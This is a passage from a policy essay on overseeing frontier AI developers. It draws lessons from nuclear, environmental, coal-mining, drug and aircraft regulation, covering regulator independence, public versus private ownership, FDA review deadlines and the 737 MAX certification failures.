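Inspectors of AI developers would need some secrecy, as INPO does. Employees may speak more freely if their words stay private, and a published account of a model's hacking methods could help criminals. But secrecy can also hide failure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made plants report their emissions to the public, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. An AI body could be required to publish how many violations it found, how long developers took to fix them and whether it delayed any release, while keeping dangerous technical details private.

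The largest developers might also write rules that suit them. Under the reported plan, Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not face evaluation at first but might later have to meet the authority's standards. Some people in the industry fear those developers would have little say in the standards. The nonprofit ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects more generally that companies which might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

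A rule can be too weak to protect the public and still too expensive for a small competitor. For example, the authority might require a costly set of tests that every large developer already passes. This would keep newcomers out without making the large developers any safer.

Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board and have developers elect the industry's representatives, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. The federal supervisor would decide which developers had to join. These measures would make it harder for one company to control the body, but the industry would still have influence because candidates for the independent seats would need support from a majority of its board members. Those members could block anyone likely to vote against a profitable release.

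## Are state-owned operators more careful than private ones?

A government that doubts private companies will police themselves could own the operator, which would then have no private shareholders pressing it to cut costs. Economic theory does not settle whether this would improve safety, but governments and private companies have run the same kinds of plants for decades, and researchers have compared their safety records.

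### Public and private plants under the same law

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared government-owned and private American facilities that do the same work under the same environmental rules. Their clean-air sample covered 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. Their drinking-water sample covered 4,277 utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for each facility's type or size, its recent record, its state, the year, and poverty and income in its county.

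| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean-air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air breach | 1% less likely | No |
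| Financial penalty after a clean-air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. A public water utility committed about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra every 50 years. It failed to test or report properly about 0.18 more times a year, or one extra failure every five or six years.

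Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Regulators also have less leverage over public bodies. A fine on a city's waterworks takes money from the residents the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close the only water supplier in town.

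Public bodies can also ask legislators to excuse them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, lost a series of court decisions over a dam that threatened an endangered species. Congress then exempted the dam. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 warning by the political scientists Wilson and Rachal: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

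Public and private facilities faced the same law, so weaker rules cannot explain the difference. But the study cannot show whether public managers are less careful by nature or break more rules because they expect lenient treatment. Public utilities may also have a harder job, perhaps because of older pipes or dirtier rivers. The testing and reporting failures are the most persuasive result because a utility can take samples on time even if its river is dirty.

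The clean-air difference was also no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro widened the sample from power plants and hospitals to all large sources of air pollution. An earlier study of water utilities by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results agree with theirs. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

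These results count against the idea that public ownership alone makes an operator careful, although none of the violations was a catastrophe and a late water sample is a poor guide to how an operator would handle a reactor.

### American reactors change owners

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Price regulation had let the utilities pass many of their costs on to customers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

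Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that changed hands with the change at those that did not. If, for example, incidents fell from ten to six a year in the first group and from ten to eight in the second, the estimated effect of the transfer would be a fall of two, because the second group also had two fewer incidents. This method removes national trends and fixed differences between plants, but it can mislead if safety in the two groups was already following different trends. Hausman found no sign of that before the transfers.

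An earlier version, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these estimates of the effect of a transfer:

| Measure | Change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates for the first three measures are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could still rule out even moderate increases. Output also rose at the reactors that changed ownership, which would normally expose them to more incidents.

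Her explanation is that the new owners lost a great deal of money whenever a reactor stopped unexpectedly, because electricity sold for much more than it cost to produce once a reactor was built. Better maintenance therefore paid for itself. In a later summary, Hausman (2014) stressed that this depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. She also noted that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly, and that owners might skip repairs on plants close to retirement.

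The safety gain may be smaller than she found, or absent. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Neither she nor Lei and Tsai found that safety got worse.

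The sellers were mostly investor-owned utilities, so these studies compare two kinds of private operator. They suggest that stronger profit incentives do not necessarily make routine operation less safe when accidents interrupt sales and a regulator can shut down the plant, but many harms from an AI model would not interrupt its sales.

### Chinese coal mines change supervisors

Chinese coal mining was extremely dangerous in the 1990s and early 2000s. In 2003, large "key" state mines produced 48% of the country's coal, mines owned by local governments 17%, and township and village mines 35%. According to official figures from that period, the death rate in township and village mines was several times higher than in the key state mines.

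That gap alone is weak evidence about the effect of ownership. The township and village mines were smaller and had less machinery, and many had close ties to local governments, so they were not simply private. Small mines could also hide deaths more easily, so the true gap may have been wider.

*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) avoids the problem by studying only key state mines. The state always owned these mines, but the level of government in charge changed twice. In March 1998 the central government handed their management and safety supervision to the provinces, hoping to make the mines profitable. In February 2001 it took back safety supervision but left management with the provinces.

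Jia and Nie used data from 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005, when the average death rate was about 2.5 per million tonnes of coal. They estimate that decentralisation raised the rate by roughly 1.2. Higher production does not explain the rise, because death rates tended to be lower where output was higher.

They blame collusion between mines and local officials. In their model, a mine can use a safe method or a cheaper one that sometimes kills people. To use the cheaper one, it has to bribe local officials, who also gain from the tax on coal. The officials ask for a fraction (1 − *t* − *st*)/(2(1 − *t*)) of the mine's after-tax revenue, where *t* is the tax rate and *s* is the share of the tax that the local government keeps. At a tax rate of 20%, they ask for 50% if the local government keeps none of the tax and 37.5% if it keeps all of it. More local control therefore lowers the bribe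 and makes the dangerous method more attractive. The risk of being caught and punished discourages collusion, so the model predicts fewer deaths where newspapers are more likely to expose accidents.

Secret deals are easier between people who know each other, so Jia and Nie checked whether the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province. During the decentralised years, provinces with a native in that post had about 4 more deaths per million tonnes than other provinces, which exceeds the period's average rate of 3.3. There was no significant gap before 1998 or after 2001. They found a similar result when they compared the same official's record under the different arrangements. Provinces with more newspapers had fewer deaths, as predicted, but that result was not significant in the same-official comparison.

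Court cases and press reports make the mechanism believable. In July 2001 a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County, Guangxi, and local officials helped the mine's owner conceal the accident. Investigators later found that the county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over two years.

The 2001 reform helps separate the effects of ownership and oversight. The state still owned the mines and provincial governments still managed them, but a central agency now supervised their safety, and death rates fell. Before 1998, a central ministry both managed and supervised the mines, yet they were safer than under the provinces. Jia and Nie's results therefore support keeping supervisors independent of local financial interests more clearly than they support separating supervisors from managers.

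Other things changed in the same years, and the published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), describes the link between decentralisation and deaths as a correlation. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) concludes that false reporting almost certainly cannot explain the great improvement in safety after 2003. He attributes part of it to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances.

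Shanxi province changed the ownership of private mines by forcing them to merge into larger enterprises, partly for safety and partly to stop corrupt officials from profiting. China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights organisation, did not doubt the province's sincerity but called relying on nationalisation alone untenable. It had traced the mine deaths largely to collusion between officials and mine operators.

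### Nuclear power under four arrangements

Studies of violations and mine deaths cover harms that are common enough to count. Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI because its worst accidents are rare and their damage spreads far beyond the operator and its customers. Four countries built large nuclear industries with different owners and overseers.

| | Soviet Union to 1986 | France | United States | Japan to 2011 |
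|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the reactors? | State ministries | EDF, a state-owned utility | Mostly private utilities | Private utilities |
| Who checked them? | A new inspectorate of the same state | A ministry office, then an independent authority from 2006 | The Atomic Energy Commission, then a separate regulator from 1975 | An agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
| Nuclear electricity in a typical year | About 170 TWh (1985) | About 430 TWh (2005) | About 800 TWh (2010) | About 280 TWh (2010) |
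| Share of all electricity | About 10% | Nearly 80% | About 20% | Nearly 30% |
| Worst accident | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fuel melting at Saint-Laurent, 1969 and 1980 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Who could order a shutdown? | The ministries, in practice | Ministers, later also the authority | The commission, then the regulator | The industry ministry |

### The Soviet Union before Chernobyl

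Soviet ministries designed, built and ran the country's reactors. Those at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, were RBMKs, a type that uses graphite to sustain the reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the reaction, so when more water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and boil still more.

The second fault was in the control rods. Operators lower these rods into the core to stop the reaction, but the RBMK's rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. If the rods were almost fully out when operators lowered them, the graphite initially pushed water away from the bottom of the core and briefly increased the power there. In some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore set off a power surge.

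Engineers saw this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The chief designer's organisation informed other plants and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had already damaged the fuel of another RBMK and indicated that the design was unstable. Soviet secrecy kept most operators from learning about that accident.

On 25 April 1986 Chernobyl's staff were preparing to test a safety system while shutting down reactor 4. A grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep generating electricity, which delayed the shutdown by about nine hours and left the test to a less prepared night shift. Early the next morning the staff ran the reactor at very low power with nearly all the control rods out. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months,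 and the authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people from their homes.

Soviet officials at first blamed the operators. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave much more weight to the faulty design and to poor attitudes to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It also judged the country's oversight ineffective. The safety inspectorate was only three years old at the time of the accident and much weaker than the ministries that built and ran the reactors. After the accident, engineers modified the remaining RBMKs to reduce both faults, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain why nobody had done so earlier.

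### France's state-owned utility

France also relied on the state, with very different results. It nationalised its electricity companies in 1946 to form EDF, and after the oil crisis of 1973 the government chose to build reactors as fast as EDF could manage. EDF connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, all of a few standard designs. None of them has had an accident that caused serious harm outside the plant. Fuel melted at two older reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980, but caused little damage beyond the site.

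For most of this period France had no independent nuclear regulator. The safety office was part of the industry ministry, which wanted the programme to succeed. Many of the office's technical experts worked for the Atomic Energy Commissariat, a state body that also developed reactors. France separated these functions gradually, and a 2006 law created an independent Nuclear Safety Authority.

The authority has since ordered EDF to shut down reactors while the state owned more than 80% of the company. In October 2016 it ordered five reactors shut down early to check for weak steel in their steam generators, just before winter, when France uses the most electricity. In September 2017 it made EDF close all four reactors at Tricastin until the company strengthened a canal embankment that an earthquake might have broken. These orders meet the test of restraint because they cost a powerful operator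 and its owner a lot of money.

Under the earlier French system, EDF could also learn from a near miss. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant near Bordeaux and disabled some of its safety equipment. EDF then reviewed flood protection at all its plants, seven years before the independent authority existed.

### The United States divides its atomic agency

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and from then on the AEC had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes a close alliance among the utilities, the AEC and its congressional oversight committee, each of which had an interest in keeping the others content.

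Outsiders broke up the alliance between the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the nuclear industry before Congress did. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a lawsuit that forced the AEC to study the environmental effects of reactors itself instead of relying on the utilities' reports. The commission did not appeal, and licensing stopped for 18 months. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles.

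The next year, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core. Opponents accused the AEC of suppressing information and intimidating staff who had doubts. The hearings damaged the commission's credibility but also produced stricter rules, which the AEC applied even to reactors already licensed. Congress voted in 1974 to abolish the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

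Benson measured scrutiny by how long reactors waited for an operating licence. Those licensed before the Calvert Cliffs decision had waited 21 months on average, while those under review at the time waited 46. He then compared these waits with the reactors' later records, adjusting for technical features, age and economic conditions. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents a month. If this relationship held for large changes, a rise from 21 to 46 months would correspond to about 27% fewer incidents.

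Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement, and minor incidents may not indicate the risk of a meltdown. But an earlier study by Linda Cohen, which he cites, suggests that obstruction was not the only cause of the delays. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections she examined, yet cases with objections about accidents took 11 months longer on average. She concluded that most of the delay came from the regulator's own uncertainty about safety.

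The NRC soon showed that it would stop reactors. In March 1979 it ordered five to close because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. Two weeks later, a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island, a private plant whose regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government owns, runs nuclear plants under the same regulator as private American operators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1975 a worker at TVA's Browns Ferry plant used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of one reactor's emergency equipment. By the end of 1985 safety problems had led TVA to shut down all five of its operating reactors, and the NRC did not let the first restart until 1988. Federal ownership did not make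 TVA careful or protect it from the regulator, though one operator's record is not enough to show how public operators behave in general.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's reactors belonged almost entirely to private regional utilities. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated them, but it was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power and moved officials between promoting and regulating it. After the Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulator had come to serve the companies it oversaw, a problem known as regulatory capture.

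The problem was already evident in the agency's handling of a whistleblower. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage at Fukushima. Japanese officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public didn't learn of the falsified records until two years later.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research and did not build new defences. TEPCO gave the nuclear regulator this figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The radiation has killed few if any people, but the evacuation and its hardships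 led to more than 2,000 deaths.

The industry ministry had legal power over unsafe reactors, but Japanese leaders were used to governing the utilities by persuasion. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan wanted the Hamaoka plant closed because of its earthquake risk. He had no clear power to order the closure himself, so he asked the owner, which agreed.

In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the industry ministry. The new authority has stopped both state-controlled and private operators from running reactors. By 2021 the government had taken a majority stake in TEPCO to keep it solvent. That year the authority barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a privately owned reactor at Tsuruga restart because a geological fault might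 run beneath it.

### Does separation matter more than ownership?

Ownership does not explain these safety records well. State operators ran Chernobyl, but they also ran France's reactors, which have long operated without a comparable accident. Private operators ran Fukushima and most American reactors. The overseer's independence explains the records somewhat better, because both disasters happened where that independence was weak. In each case, people inside the industry had recognised the danger years earlier, and no overseer forced them to act.

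France's clean nuclear record is weaker evidence than it seems against the need for independent oversight. EDF built its whole fleet before the country had an independent regulator, and its 58 reactors had run for roughly 1,200 reactor-years by 2006 without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. Worldwide, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011 and had two such disasters, or one every 7,250 reactor-years. If EDF's reactors had been exactly as dangerous as the world average, the chance of no such disaster would still have been about 85%, so the record doesn't show whether France was safer than average without independent oversight.

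In the United States, scrutiny of nuclear power increased from about 1970, while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still both promoted and regulated the industry. Benson's figures show reviews getting longer well before the two roles were split. Lawsuits, critical scientists and new commissioners had already changed the AEC's behaviour. The split may have mattered mainly because it left no one at the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a duty to promote the industry, which made it harder to relax that scrutiny later.

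Operators can also differ greatly under the same regulator. The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than TEPCO's Fukushima plant and was hit by a tsunami of similar height. Its private owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had built it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. Tohoku had the same weak regulator as TEPCO but had made a better decision decades earlier, when no regulator required it.

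The technology and sites also differed. Soviet RBMKs lacked the strong containment buildings that limited the harm at Three Mile Island, and no French plant faces a tsunami like Fukushima's. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that American reactors run much more reliably than those in other highly developed economies, and that such gaps persist. National differences this large could easily hide the effect of an owner or a regulator, although reliability is not the same as safety.

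Regulators need more than formal separation from operators. The Soviet inspectorate and the Japanese agency both had that separation, but they answered to governments that wanted the electricity and had little practice at refusing them. The regulators that did stop reactors, in France after 2006, in the United States, and in Japan after 2012, had their own legal authority and did not report to the ministry in charge of expanding nuclear power.

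An overseer's independence therefore probably matters more for preventing disasters than who owns the operator, but the evidence comes only from two disasters and from Chinese mines, where central control without separation also did fairly well. Ownership still matters indirectly. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators go easier on public bodies, so a state-owned operator may need a stronger overseer than a private one.

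For a government AI laboratory, this would mean giving the power to stop a model to someone who does not report to the minister who wants to use it. Secrecy would be a greater obstacle than it was in French or American nuclear power. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant could sue the AEC because they knew what it was approving. A laboratory that worked for the armed forces, however, could classify its accidents, and its own staff might learn no more about them than Chernobyl's operators knew about the accident at Leningrad.

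## What makes public licensing of private firms work?

Licensing is a mixed arrangement in which a public agency holds release authority. Nuclear regulators have this power, but the utilities they oversee have rarely had to compete for customers. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers compete for very large markets, as AI developers do, and a delay of a few months can be very costly. In the United States, they need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before the public can use a new product.

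### From drug trial to withdrawal

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually have three phases. In the first, the company looks for a tolerable dose in a few dozen people. In the second, it looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and in the third, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The company then submits the evidence with a proposed label, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

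The FDA reviews drug companies' reports and does not test drugs itself, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. The agency therefore depends on companies to report honestly. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* describes how three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs.

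The burden of proof in drug licensing has shifted toward companies. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA rejected the application. Since 1962, it has had to wait until the FDA finds the drug both safe and effective, so a delay at the agency now prevents sales instead of allowing them. The proposal to have CAISI evaluate AI models is weaker than even the 1938 law, because CAISI could not refuse a model.

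After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law in 1962 that gave the FDA power over drug trials as well as sales. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, recounts that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately. But the old law left experimental use almost uncontrolled. Doctors gave thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans as an investigational drug, and ten women who took it in early pregnancy had babies with deformities. A licence that covered only the sale of AI models would leave a similar gap, because developers use unreleased models in their own laboratories.

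After approving a drug, the FDA can still add warnings to its label or withdraw the approval, though companies usually remove a dangerous drug themselves. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, giving up about $2.5 billion in annual sales. Withdrawals are rare, and the agency mostly corrects its mistakes by changing how doctors use a drug. Of 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for official action (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Those actions included 61 of the FDA's most prominent warnings and three withdrawals.

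### The dispute over delay

The 1962 law made approval much more demanding. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) argued that patients lost more from such requirements than they gained. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

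To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model that predicts the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but caused losses of $300–400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

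Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, thought the FDA overregulated drugs but found problems with Peltzman's study. The decline in new drugs began before the law took effect, and a similar decline occurred abroad. Companies may also have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman's model explains the earlier fall, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, but it rests on only 15 annual observations. He also measured a drug's value by what people paid for it, although useless medicines have often sold well. A later study by Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s, still estimated that regulation reduced new drug introductions by 60%. The law probably slowed innovation, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

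A comparison with Britain gives more direct evidence of delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell listed medicines that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not, and judged that most should have been available in the United States. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff attributed this largely to one distrustful official who could block them. But the delay also spared Americans harm from one of the missing heart drugs, practolol, which its maker withdrew from general use after it damaged some British patients' eyes.

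The FDA had political reasons to be slow. Its commissioner said in the 1970s that he could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. Journalists can interview the victims of a bad drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it could have saved them. By Gieringer's simple method, a one-year delay to a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year results in 1,000 deaths.

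The FDA became faster without losing its power to refuse drugs. In 1974 a senior official retracted its earlier denials that American patients were missing useful drugs, and Wardell testified that the agency had improved markedly. By the mid-1980s, reforms had cut approval times for important drugs by as much as 40%, to an average of 19 months.

### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines. It has six months to review the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, but the agency risks losing support when Congress decides whether to renew the fees.

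Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics warned the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. Companies pay for a drug's review whether or not the FDA approves it, which removes the most direct incentive to approve. But the industry helps negotiate each renewal of the fees, so it can demand faster reviews in return.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) tested whether the deadlines did harm. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, counting how many later received the FDA's most serious warning or were withdrawn for safety by their manufacturers. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published new figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had such problems,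 compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the 5% rate, the first group would have had four or five.

Officials might have rushed these decisions, or difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, favour the first explanation. They found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and suggest that officials then had too little time to settle the warnings and risk-management plans. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the question with corrected data and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in finding no link.

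Nicholas Downing and colleagues later found 1.9 times as many safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05, as Healio (2017) reported. Some of their drugs came from the same years as Carpenter's, so this is not a fully independent check. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as others, so speed alone is unlikely to be the cause. The greater danger is a fixed date that pushes officials to settle a doubtful case. An agency could reduce that danger by extending the review whenever a serious question remains open.

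### How an aircraft gets its certificate

A manufacturer that designs a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, through calculations, ground tests and flights. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each finished aircraft. For a new version of an existing airliner, the manufacturer can ask for an amended certificate, and many unchanged parts need to meet only the older rules.

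The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation, so the law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's own employees. These employees know the design well, and the manufacturer does not have to wait for a busy official. However, the company they check also pays and promotes them. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work in the 2010s, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

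### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus that used less fuel. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down, but the software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had reason to play down the differences between the planes.

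Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, but some of the FAA specialists responsible for the aircraft did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). It had certified the original 737 half a century earlier.

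On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond. In December it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe followed a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and kept it out of service for 20 months.

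Investigators disagreed about how far the licensing system was to blame. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports that the Democratic majority on the House committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler notes that one of those assumptions was how quickly pilots would react. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a wrongly calibrated sensor and the crew's response. A panel set up by the US transport department defended delegation and concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

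The panel's defence is partly right, because an FAA engineer who had not heard about the stronger version of MCAS could not have judged it any better than a Boeing employee. But Boeing gave its delegated employees reasons to keep quiet, and some of them did not pass on safety concerns they knew about. Delegation saves time only if the overseer can trust what the delegates tell it.

In December 2020 Congress tightened the system. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve each of their employees who checks designs on its behalf. The law also forbids managers to interfere with those employees. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, and then stopped Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 a month until October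 2025. This time the agency imposed high costs on a powerful manufacturer without waiting for deaths, although its own factory inspections had missed the fault.

### Learning from near misses

The MAX crashes interrupted a long improvement in safety. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a fall of more than 97%. Certification does not explain all of this improvement, since engines also became more reliable and pilots got better simulators and warning systems. But the industry grew quickly over the same period, so licensing clearly did not prevent mass deployment.

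Aviation also learned from mistakes that nearly caused accidents. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but TWA had not received the warning. In 1976 the government created a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics.

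NASA runs the reporting system because people might not trust the FAA, which can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA will usually not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. A similar system for AI would help employees who know of a danger but fear their employer's reaction, though it could not reveal a problem that nobody had spotted, such as Anthropic's first break-in.

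### Which design choices matter?

Most features of a licensing system affect both speed and restraint, and not always in opposite directions.

| Design choice | Effect on deployment | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, well-paid reviewers | Shorter queues and fewer needless questions | Reviewers notice what a company has left out |
| Deadlines | Faster and more predictable decisions | Officials may settle doubtful cases too soon |
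| Fees paid by industry | Money for more reviewers | Companies gain influence when the fees come up for renewal |
| Checks by company employees | Less waiting for officials | Employees may hide problems from the overseer |
| Confidential incident reports | Fewer long groundings, if faults come to light early | Overseers can act before a disaster |
| Power to withdraw | Approval on less evidence | Mistaken approvals do less harm, if the agency acts quickly |
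| Liability | More caution before launch | Companies keep looking for dangers after approval |

Skilled reviewers help sustain both commercial deployment and restraint, so spending less on them is a mistake. Civil-service pay is too low to attract top AI engineers, but fees from developers could cover higher salaries if Congress lifted the pay limit. A charge on all leading developers, at a rate fixed in law for many years, would give them less influence over the regulator than fees that they renegotiate regularly.

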